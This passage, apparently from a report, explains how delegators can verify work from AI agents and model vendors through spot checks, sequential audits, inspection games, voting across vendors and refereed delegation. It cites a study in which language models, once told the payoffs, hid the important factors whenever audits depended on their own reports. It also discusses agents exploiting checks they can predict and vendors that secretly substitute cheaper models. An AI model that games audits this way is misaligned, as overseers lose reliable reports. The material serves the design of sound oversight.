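The delegator can also use a sample with no errors to put a likely upper limit on *f*, the share of items that are wrong. With perfect checks, (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean checks, the delegator can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the items are wrong. If the true share were higher, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. In a data set of 2,000 rows, 3% is still about 60 wrong rows.

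If an imperfect check catches an error with probability *d*, the limit after *n* clean checks rises to 3/(*nd*). The best version of DeepFact-Eval, the AI checker described earlier, passes about 20% of unsupported claims, so 100 clean verdicts from it would give a limit of 3.75%. That 20% is an average over many kinds of error. If the checker can never recognize a particular kind, *d* is zero for that kind and no number of checks will find it.

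### Many weak checks on a model vendor

Even a check that misses 99% of bad items can work if the delegator or an auditor makes enough of them. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, use this to catch vendors that secretly serve a cheaper model:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment that fixes the full-precision version of the model it sells.
2. With every response, it sends a commitment to a record of how the model chose each token.
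3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. It reveals itself only after a response arrives, and then asks for a proof.
4. The vendor reruns the request with the full-precision model in a protected environment, which reports how far the recorded choices depart from that model's.

Rounding also causes small departures in honest responses, so the test needs a high threshold for flagging cheating. Guo and colleagues estimate that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000 honest responses. It flags 42% to 99% of responses from a smaller substitute model, but only about 1% to 10% of those from the right model run at lower precision.

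Suppose the vendor cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of the bad responses. Then *fd* is 0.1%, and about 3,000 audited requests give a 95% chance of at least one detection, whether the vendor answers a million requests a day or a billion. Because this number stays fixed, the method is practical even though a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original response. Keeping the records slows the service by 1% or less.

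The 95% figure assumes that the auditor acts on a single alarm. To protect honest vendors, Guo and colleagues suggest tolerating up to three alarms in 3,000 audits. An auditor that ran 3,000 audits a day would then catch this vendor on only about 35% of days, but would almost certainly catch it within a month.

A customer that can check only 200 requests has an 18% chance of seeing even one alarm, so the method suits an auditor acting for many customers. It also assumes that the vendor cheats on at least 10% of requests. The auditor would need about 300,000 audits to have the same 95% chance of seeing an alarm if the vendor cheated on only 0.1%.

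### One fatal error among a thousand items

Suppose an agent delivers a table of 1,000 drug doses, and one of them would kill a patient. A 5% sample contains 50 doses, so it misses the fatal one 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the delegator would have to check 950 doses.

If *k* items are wrong and the delegator checks a share *π* of the delivery, it misses all of them with probability about (1 − *π*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A 5% sample misses all the wrong items 60% of the time if there are ten and 5% of the time if there are 59. Spot checks therefore suit deliveries where the harm grows with the number of errors, such as a mailing list with some outdated addresses. They give little protection if a single error can ruin the job.

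A hostile agent can make random checks less likely to catch it by putting all of the harm in a few places. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for cloud companies that fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on a customer's data. The paper's system divides the training run into blocks, and a secure enclave recomputes the ones the customer selects. If the company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten catches it about 65% of the time. But the company's best strategy is to tamper with as few blocks as possible.

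The customer can respond by choosing which blocks to check based on the threat. A customer worried about poisoned training data can check the block where data enters the model at each training step, rather than spreading checks over the whole run. In the drug example, the delegator could have a program compare every dose with a known safe maximum and save the random checks for subtler mistakes.

### Checking the costly items more often

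Suppose an agent has copied the amounts from 1,000 invoices worth $2 million in total, and the ten largest make up half of that. If the delegator checks 50 invoices at random, it covers an average of $100,000. If it instead checks the ten largest and 40 of the others at random, it covers an average of about $1.04 million. The chance of checking any particular small invoice falls only from 5% to 4%.

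A delegator that also wants to estimate the overall error rate has to correct for this choice by counting each small invoice in the sample as about 25 invoices and each large one as a single invoice.

The delegator should decide for itself which items have high stakes. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the agent's own report determines the checks. They asked language models which parts of an input had influenced an answer, then tested some parts by changing them and seeing whether the answer changed. Each test used only a few trials, so even an honest report could lose some points by chance.

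If checks cover the parts a model reports as important, the model can avoid them by reporting that nothing was important. Researchers explained the payoffs to five commercial models and let them choose a strategy. The models almost always hid the important factors under this rule, and reported truthfully when the checks didn't depend on the report. Rewarding a model for each factor it reports instead encourages it to claim that factors mattered when they had no influence.

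The proposed remedy is to pick some of the items to check at random, regardless of what the report says. The same applies when a remote agent labels some of its claims "minor" or "certain". The delegator can use the labels to decide where to add checks, but every item should still have some chance of being checked.

### Checking until the evidence is strong enough

The calculations so far assume that the delegator fixes the number of checks in advance. In practice, the delegator may check a few items from each job and decide each time whether the vendor has become unacceptable. If it applies an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every check, its chance of eventually accusing an honest vendor rises well above 5%.

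A sequential test allows the delegator to look as often as it likes. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed one to detect overcharging. Many vendors bill by the token, and the same text can correspond to different numbers of tokens. For example, "Morocco" might be one token or three. The customer sees only the text and the bill, so the vendor could claim the larger number. The audit works as follows:

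1. The auditor sends a randomly chosen prompt and notes how many tokens the vendor bills for the response.
2. Using the model's own probabilities, it estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text.
3. It subtracts the estimate from the billed number to get the evidence, *E*. For an honest vendor, *E* averages zero.
4. It keeps a running score *M*, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by 1 + *λE* after each response. The number *λ* controls how strongly the score reacts.
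5. It accuses the vendor if *M* ever rises above 1/*α*, where *α* is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. For a 5% rate, the threshold is 20.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on a fair game. As long as the gambler can't go into debt, the chance of reaching $20 is at most one in 20, no matter how long the game lasts. The auditor therefore has to keep *λ* small enough that the score can't become negative. If the vendor overcharges, the game favors the gambler, and the score tends to grow exponentially.

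In tests on simulated vendors, the method caught the dishonest ones within about 70 responses and flagged none of the honest ones in 150 runs for each of three models. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which a regulator might be able to demand but an ordinary delegator usually can't. The auditor can use old bills, though, so a vendor can't avoid detection by becoming honest when the audit starts.

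A delegator can apply the same idea to its own spot checks without access to the model. Suppose the vendor has promised that at most 2% of items will be wrong. The delegator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5.9 for every wrong item it finds and by 0.9 for every right one, and complains if the score passes 20. At an error rate of exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1, so the score stays the same on average. Two errors in the first seven checks are enough for a complaint. If 10% of the items are wrong, the score passes 20 after an average of 40 to 50 checks.

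The 5% limit holds only if the errors counted are real. DeepFact-Eval wrongly flags about 8% of supported claims, so a delegator that counted its flags as errors without confirming them would soon accuse an honest vendor.

### When honesty pays

A vendor that expects spot checks may decide not to cheat. In 1968, the economist Gary Becker argued that a rational offender compares the gain from an offense with the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI models.

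Let *g* be the vendor's gain from cheating on a job, *p* the probability that the delegator checks the job, *d* the probability that a check detects the cheating, and *L* the vendor's loss if caught. Cheating brings in *g* and costs *pdL* on average, so honesty pays when

*pdL* ≥ *g*.

Suppose a vendor charges $100 for a literature review and can save $20 in computing costs if its agent doesn't read the sources. The delegator checks 10% of the reviews, and each check detects the shortcut 80% of the time. The vendor then has an 8% chance of getting caught, so it must lose at least $250 when caught to deter the shortcut. Withholding the $100 fee isn't enough. The delegator could either check 25% of the reviews or require a $150 deposit that the vendor forfeits along with the fee.

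False alarms weaken the deterrent because they also punish honest vendors. If a check fails an honest job with probability *a*, the condition becomes *p*(*d* − *a*)*L* ≥ *g*. If *a* is 8%, the necessary loss in the example rises from $250 to about $278. Finding the best way to distribute checks is harder. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) gives optimal policies for several settings but leaves noisy and partial checks as an open problem.

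### Why some cheating can remain

Checks cost money, so a delegator that believes its vendor is honest will be tempted to stop making them. Game theorists call this kind of conflict an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple example from the Munich transit system. Suppose, with invented prices, that a ticket costs €3, the fine for traveling without one is €60, and each check costs the transit company €1.50. The payoffs are as follows:

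| | Passenger buys a ticket | Passenger doesn't buy a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| **Company checks** | company +€1.50, passenger −€3 | company +€58.50, passenger −€60 |
| **Company doesn't check** | company +€3, passenger −€3 | company €0, passenger €0 |

If every passenger buys a ticket, the company saves money by not checking. Passengers then have no reason to buy tickets, which makes checking worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act at random and neither can gain by changing its probabilities:

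- The company checks 3/60, or 5%, of passengers. The average fine for traveling without a ticket is then €3, the same as the fare.
- A share of 1.50/60, or 2.5%, of passengers travel without a ticket. The average check then brings in €1.50 in fines, exactly what it costs.

The same calculation applies to the literature review. Suppose the vendor loses $500 if caught, each check costs the delegator $8, and catching a bad review is worth $400 to the delegator. In equilibrium, the delegator checks 5% of all reviews (20/(0.8 × 500)), and the vendor cheats on 2.5% of all reviews (8/(0.8 × 400)).

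If the vendor's loss doubles to $1,000 but the delegator gets none of the extra money, the delegator makes half as many checks and the vendor still cheats on 2.5% of reviews. In the equilibrium that Agarwal and colleagues derive for a pair of AI models, the rate of good behavior likewise depends only on the auditing model's rewards. Making checks cheaper does reduce cheating. If a check cost $4 instead of $8, the vendor would cheat on 1.25% of reviews.

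The delegator can do better by committing in advance to a rate of checking. In an arms control version of the game, Avenhaus shows that an inspector that credibly announces a strict enough policy can get the other side to comply. In the example, a contract that required the delegator to check 6% of reviews would make honesty the vendor's best choice. But the delegator would have to keep paying for checks that almost never found anything.

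### Choosing the items after delivery

The real Munich inspectors did worse than the theory predicts. A newspaper reported in 1997 that the fines they collected covered only about half of the inspectors' cost. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognize the inspectors and could leave before a check.

A remote agent could also exploit checks it can predict. The delegator should therefore wait for the complete delivery, save a copy that the vendor can't change, and only then draw its sample, just as the coin tosses in Freivalds' test should come after the answer. IMMACULATE follows this order. Planted questions with known answers also work only if the agent can't recognize them.

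Checks made during a long job can reveal a pattern. In the fine-tuning system, the cloud company can see when its enclaves start running, so it may learn how often the customer checks and which blocks the customer prefers. Jin, Zhang and colleagues recommend waiting until the end of the job to check, if possible. A customer that has to start earlier can change its strategy often or give every block an equal chance of being chosen.

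### A penalty the vendor can't escape

Volunteer computing projects faced this problem early. SETI@home, for example, used hundreds of thousands of volunteers' computers to search radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Organizers of such projects can't see what happens on volunteers' machines, and a few volunteers may send false results on purpose.

Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* describes a system in which the project checks a random share of each volunteer's results. If it finds a false result, it bans the volunteer and redoes all the work that volunteer has sent.

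Suppose the project checks 10% of results and gives each volunteer 50 pieces of work. A saboteur who falsifies everything will almost certainly get caught, and the project will then discard all their results. A saboteur does the most damage by falsifying about one piece in five, which leaves a little over a one-third chance of escaping every check. If 5% of volunteers are saboteurs who do this, then by Sarmenta's formula at most about 0.4% of accepted results will be false. The checks slow the project by about 11%, whereas having two volunteers do every piece would at least double the work.

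This result depends on the ban. If saboteurs can leave after ten pieces and rejoin under new names, the limit rises from 0.4% to 5%, the same as with no checks. A remote agent's vendor can also disappear and return under another name, unless the delegator knows which company it is dealing with or holds a deposit. Losing its reputation can also be a penalty, but only if a new name is worth less than the old one.

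Paying the participants gives them another reason to cheat, since they can claim credit for work they never did. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposes a scheme that makes such cheating unprofitable. It also proposes stronger schemes that let participants prove with high probability that they have done most of their assigned work, though they could still skip a small part.

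### Agents that don't respond to penalties

The deterrence condition assumes that whoever controls the work can respond to the penalty. Telling an AI agent about rewards doesn't necessarily improve its work. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two language models on 60 tasks of the kind people give personal assistants. Adding incentives to the instructions had no detectable effect on the success rate in 240 runs. A policy that gave the models more resources for harder tasks raised the success rate on the hardest group from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost.

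This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models follow explicit payoffs. Their models had to choose between strategies they could all carry out, while Su's models had to solve problems, and a payoff can't give a model an ability it lacks.

A penalty on the vendor can still work, because the vendor chooses the agent's model, computing time and training. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small coding model together with a second model that decided when to audit its answers, and adjusted the rewards for both during training. This reduced made-up answers on programming tasks by up to 52% compared with their best alternative.

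Penalties reduce honest mistakes only to the extent that the vendor can prevent them. They may also fail to deter an agent that stands to gain a great deal from cheating. If a backdoor in a patch were worth $1 million to an attacker and the chance of getting caught were 8%, the penalty would have to be at least $12.5 million, and few vendors would put down a deposit that large to write a patch.

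## Giving the same job to several vendors and comparing the results

A spot check works only if someone can recognize a wrong item. A delegator without the skill or data to do that can give the whole job to several vendors and compare the results. This exposes mistakes that only some vendors make, so it is less useful when all the vendors often make the same mistake.

### What a majority vote can achieve

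The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic mathematics in 1785. His jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives in modern form, concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%.

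If each of three vendors is right with probability *p*, then

chance that the majority is right = *p*<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that all three vendors are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If each vendor is right 90% of the time, the total is 72.9% + 24.3% = 97.2%.

| Each vendor is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
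|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

In the last row, each vendor is wrong more often than right, and adding vendors makes the result worse.

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Vendors that never communicate can still make the same mistake because they read the same misleading document or learned the same bad habit. Suppose that every vendor makes the same mistake on 4% of jobs, and that the vendors err independently on the rest. If each vendor is still right 90% of the time overall, the majority of three is now right only 94.9% of the time. Adding more vendors cannot raise that above 96%.

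The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty. On jobs that share a misleading document, the vendors' remaining errors may well be independent, but each vendor is probably wrong more often than right. It is therefore rarely reasonable to assume, for the same set of jobs, both that the vendors' errors are independent and that each vendor is right more often than wrong.

Many jobs have more than two possible answers, which can help because two vendors that are both wrong may give different answers, and the delegator then sees that there is no majority. But some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) show in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* that if voters are more likely to give that answer than the right one, a large enough group will almost always choose it.

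### Programs written separately that fail together

Software engineers tried this idea long before AI agents existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the programs then run on each input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

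Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had tested.

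They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for life-critical software, because the required failure rates are so low.

### The same experiment with coding agents

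*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. It used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

On the million test inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

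Most of these shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake would report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 2.

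Changing the programming language or the agent did not prevent the mistake. Among pairs of programs in different languages that had both failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from different agent systems, it was 87 of 158.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote in each:

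| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures in the worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

The average overstates how much voting would help a typical delegator. The worst program accounts for 218 of the 387 failures, and voting removes nearly all of its errors because the other programs don't share them. Voting does not correct the circle mistake when two members of a group have made it. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, about 31% of all groups contain at least two of those 18, which would account for almost all of the average of 131 failures that remain after voting.

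This comparison used one specification, with one attempt for each combination of agent, model and language. The specification is decades old, and the models may have learned from some of the same material about it. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect that a shared specification causes shared mistakes, but there is no known published study that tested this. A delegator could describe the job in different words to each vendor, but the vendors might then do slightly different jobs.

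### A jury of language models

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested voting on questions with a definite final answer. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. A panel of models from different developers then solved the problem once each, without seeing the candidates or one another's work. Liu chose the answer most of the panel agreed on.

The main comparison was with self-consistency, which takes the most common of the single model's 12 answers. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the jury raised the score from 36.7% (11 problems) to 56.7% (17 problems). None of the 12 candidates was right for the other 13 problems, so no way of choosing among them could have done better. When the first model scored its own candidates instead, the score was only 30%.

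The gain was much smaller on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The score rose from 33.3% to 35.9%, a difference of five questions, which could easily be chance. The pool contained a right answer for 53% of the questions, so the jury often failed to choose a right answer when one was available.

Liu derives a formula for the errors that voting can't reveal because every model gives the same wrong answer. Let *M* be the number of models, *a* their average accuracy and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. Let *s* be the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. With *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1, the formula for three models is

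undetectable error rate = *s*<sup>3</sup> × (1 − *a*) × ((1 − *a*)*k* + 1)/(*k* + 1) × ((1 − *a*)*k* + 2)/(*k* + 2).

The part after *s*<sup>3</sup> is the chance that all three models are wrong, and *s*<sup>3</sup> is the chance that they then choose the same wrong answer. Each additional model adds another factor of *s* and another fraction of the same form.

If three vendors are each right 90% of the time, *s* is one half, and their errors are independent, all three give the same wrong answer on about one job in 8,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.47, the average Liu measured between models from different developers, this happens on about one job in 230.

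In the experiments, this rate was zero on the AIME problems, 3% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Some of the shared GPQA errors occurred because every model followed the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

Unanimous answers are more reliable on some tasks than on others. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a panel of four models was unanimous 85% of the time, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 77% of the unanimous answers were right.

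Voting can also do worse than using the best vendor alone. If one vendor is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time. A delegator that knew which vendor was best could ignore the others or weight the votes by skill, but it often doesn't know.

### Settling a dispute with one small check

A majority vote fails if most of the vendors are dishonest and give the same wrong answer. For some computations, the delegator can get the right answer even if only one vendor is honest. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a general method for this, known as refereed delegation. It relies on the fact that if two vendors run the same program on the same input and get different outputs, there must be a first step where their computations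 differ.

Suppose two vendors add up the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 in order. Vendor A reports 31 and vendor B reports 30. The delegator, acting as referee, finds the disputed step by bisection, which means repeatedly cutting the range of steps in half:

1. It asks for the running total after the fourth number. Both vendors say 9, so they must differ later.
2. It asks for the total after the sixth number. A says 23 and B says 22, so they differ on the fifth or sixth.
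3. It asks for the total after the fifth number. Both say 14, so they first differ on the sixth.
4. It adds 9 to 14 itself, gets 23, and rejects B's answer.

The referee has done one addition instead of seven. A computation with a million steps takes only about 20 questions, because each question halves the range of steps left to search. In a real system, vendors send hashes of the program's entire state, so the messages stay short and a vendor can't change its account later.

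An honest vendor always wins such a dispute. If every vendor is dishonest, the method can expose those that disagree with the winner, but the delegator still accepts a wrong result. If they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute arises and the method exposes none of them.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to training and running AI models. Its referee finds the training step where two vendors' results diverge, then the single mathematical operation responsible within that step. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

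The method requires honest vendors to get bit-for-bit identical results. Ordinary AI software doesn't guarantee this because of the rounding differences mentioned earlier. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order of operations, which slowed a small Llama model by about 60%. At least two vendors must also do the work, so the method takes several times as much total computing time as a single run. The cryptographic proofs described earlier need only one vendor but are much slower.

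A remote agent's work is much harder to reproduce. Two honest agents writing a market report will run different searches, read different pages and choose different words, so the first difference between their runs doesn't show that either has made a mistake. The delegator also needs hashes of intermediate states and the details of one step, which a vendor under A2A doesn't have to provide. Refereed delegation therefore suits jobs such as running a fixed statistical program on a fixed data set.

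### Comparing results that are never identical

For programs, the delegator can use the differential testing described earlier. Liu counted programs from different models as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on the same inputs. When all the models' programs agreed, 95.2% passed hidden tests, compared with 52.9% when they did not all agree. For a large program, the delegator would also have to compare changes to files, databases and other systems, and use inputs that run the parts where the programs differ.

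Some disagreements are false alarms. In the coding agent experiment, the specification allowed two ways of comparing an angle with a limit. They were equivalent in exact arithmetic but could give different answers in borderline cases, because the program had to treat nearly equal numbers as equal. Before seeing the results, a delegator should decide how large a difference matters.

When the vendors deliver reports, the client can compare their claims. If one report on the Polish bicycle lock market gives sales growth as 12% and another gives it as 7%, someone should look up the figure. Comparing reports can also reveal omissions. Suppose one report lists 20 competitors and another lists 15, with 12 appearing in both. If the two searches were independent, there are about 20 × 15 / 12 = 25 competitors in total, and the reports together list 23. If both agents tended to find the same well-known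 companies, the true number is probably higher.

When several vendors produce an essay or a logo, the delegator can choose among the versions, but their differences don't show that any of them is wrong. Interpretive work falls between these tasks and those with one correct answer. *When Models Disagree* (2026) used several models to label the themes of public comments and sorted the comments by how the models differed. A person labeled 40 of the comments independently, then saw the models' labels with supporting quotes and could revise their own labels. This was meant to direct human effort to comments the models interpreted differently, without assuming that the majority was right.

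### Vendors that share a model or an owner

If three vendors are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if two of them secretly use the same model and always give the same answer, they outvote the third whenever it disagrees. The majority is then right only 90% of the time, so the delegator pays for three jobs without getting more accuracy than one vendor would provide. In practice, two agents on the same model won't always agree, since their instructions, tools and random choices differ, but many of their errors will probably coincide.

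A shared model can be hard to notice. When Cursor launched its Composer 2 coding model in March 2026, users spotted references to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, but said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from that base. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorized commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 has the same base. A delegator that hired Cursor's agent and another agent running Kimi might have thought it was getting two unrelated opinions.

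Resellers are a more extreme case. In the study of shadow APIs described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 services ran on open-source software for redistributing other companies' models. None of the 17 documented where its answers came from, so three services with different names could have the same supplier. Vendors can also pass the job itself to the same third company.

The delegator can ask vendors to name their models and suppliers in the contract, but a vendor may substitute another without saying so. Identical strange mistakes are a warning sign, though the circle error shows that agents from different companies can make the same mistake without copying each other.

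Vendors can also collude, or one party can run several vendors under different names. If one party controls four of the 20 vendors in a directory and the delegator chooses three at random, that party gets a majority about 8.8% of the time. It gets all three, which it would need to defeat refereed delegation, about 0.35% of the time. If the delegator always uses the three cheapest vendors, the party can take all three places by undercutting the others.

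A lazy vendor may try to copy another's answer. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) has two vendors commit to their results privately before the comparison begins, so neither can copy the other. This doesn't stop them from agreeing on an answer beforehand. Keeping each vendor's name secret from the others makes that harder, unless the same party owns them.

### Using disagreement to decide what needs review

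Three vendors cost about three times as much as one, and each gets a copy of whatever confidential data the job requires. The delegator can reduce both problems by starting with two vendors and hiring a third only if they disagree. If each vendor is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and each job has only two possible answers, the first two will disagree on 18% of jobs. The delegator then pays an average of 2.18 vendors per job instead of three and still gets the right answer 97.2% of the time.

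Liu tested a similar plan, running two models on every problem and the full panel of four only when the first two disagreed. This matched the accuracy of using all four models every time, with an average of 2.2 answers per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024.

An even cheaper method is to have a second model read the first one's answer without writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses the second model to calculate how unlikely each word of the answer is. On tests of knowledge and mathematics, this measure identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. A delegator could run an open model as the second model, though short test answers are much easier to judge this way than long reports.

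When the results disagree, the delegator can also send them to a person or use neither. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues had 50 copies of one model answer multiplication problems. As they required more copies to agree before accepting an answer, the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 61% to 88%, but fewer problems got an accepted answer.

Some safety systems use two programs in this way without a vote. Knight and Leveson report that two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish railways near Gothenburg turned the signals red if two programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe fallback, which a delegator may lack if a deadline has arrived and nobody is available to review the results.

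Errors that the vendors share never reach the reviewer. In the earlier example with a trap in 4% of jobs, two vendors disagree on about 11% of jobs instead of 18%, but the proportion of agreed answers that are right falls from 98.8% to about 95%. The delegator sees fewer disagreements and may conclude that the vendors are more reliable, when they are only making the same mistakes as each other more often.

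## Errors that models from different vendors share

A majority vote can't correct mistakes that every vendor's model makes. If models from three vendors are each right 90% of the time but all fail on the same 5% of items, and their other errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Adding models that also fail on those items can't raise the majority's accuracy above 95%. Researchers have measured how often hundreds of real models fail together.

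### Three measures of shared error

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on the items they both got wrong. If a question has four options, two models that choose among the three wrong ones at random will agree a third of the time. The measure ignores how often both models are wrong, so a pair that fails together on one item in 10,000 could still score 100%. It also rises when one wrong option is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how often other models agree on a wrong answer to the same question.

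The effective number of votes starts from the error correlation, *r*. This is 0 if two models' errors are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same items. For *k* models with a mean correlation of *r*,

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In the opening example, *r* is about 0.47, so the three vendors count as about 1.5 independent votes. Adding more vendors with the same *r* could never raise that number above 1/0.47, or about 2.1. But the formula averages over pairs of models, so it doesn't measure how often all the models in a group fail together.

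The co-failure rate is the share of items on which every model in the group is wrong. It limits the group's accuracy, because choosing among the models' answers cannot produce a right answer when all of them are wrong. A group can therefore outperform its best member by at most that member's error rate minus the co-failure rate, which is five percentage points in the example.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs can't determine the co-failure rate. The proof uses a case like this one, in which two groups of vendors each do four yes-or-no jobs:

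| | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | nobody | X, Y and Z |
| Job 2 | X and Y | X |
| Job 3 | X and Z | Y |
| Job 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both groups, every vendor is wrong on two jobs and every pair fails together on one, as expected if errors were independent. Both groups therefore have a correlation of 0 and three effective votes, but the co-failure rate is zero in group 1 and 25% in group 2. The co-failure rate can mislead too. When it is low, at least one vendor usually has the right answer, but the majority may still be wrong. The majority is right on only one job in group 1 but on three in group 2.

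### How much error models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers allowed for whether the models shared a company or architecture.

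A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine models from seven developers as judges. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Groups of five were equivalent to about 2.0.

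All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Some of the pairs were hard for people too, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.7 independent votes.

Chen measured the co-failure rate directly, using 67 models from 21 companies. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Because 17 is a small number, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted a rate of only about 2%. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same five, or 7.9%, with a wider interval of 2.6% to 17.6%.

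A program graded the mathematics answers, and such programs sometimes reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes this problem in physics tests. Chen also left out models designed for long reasoning, so the 5.2% may not apply to the agents that vendors sell now.

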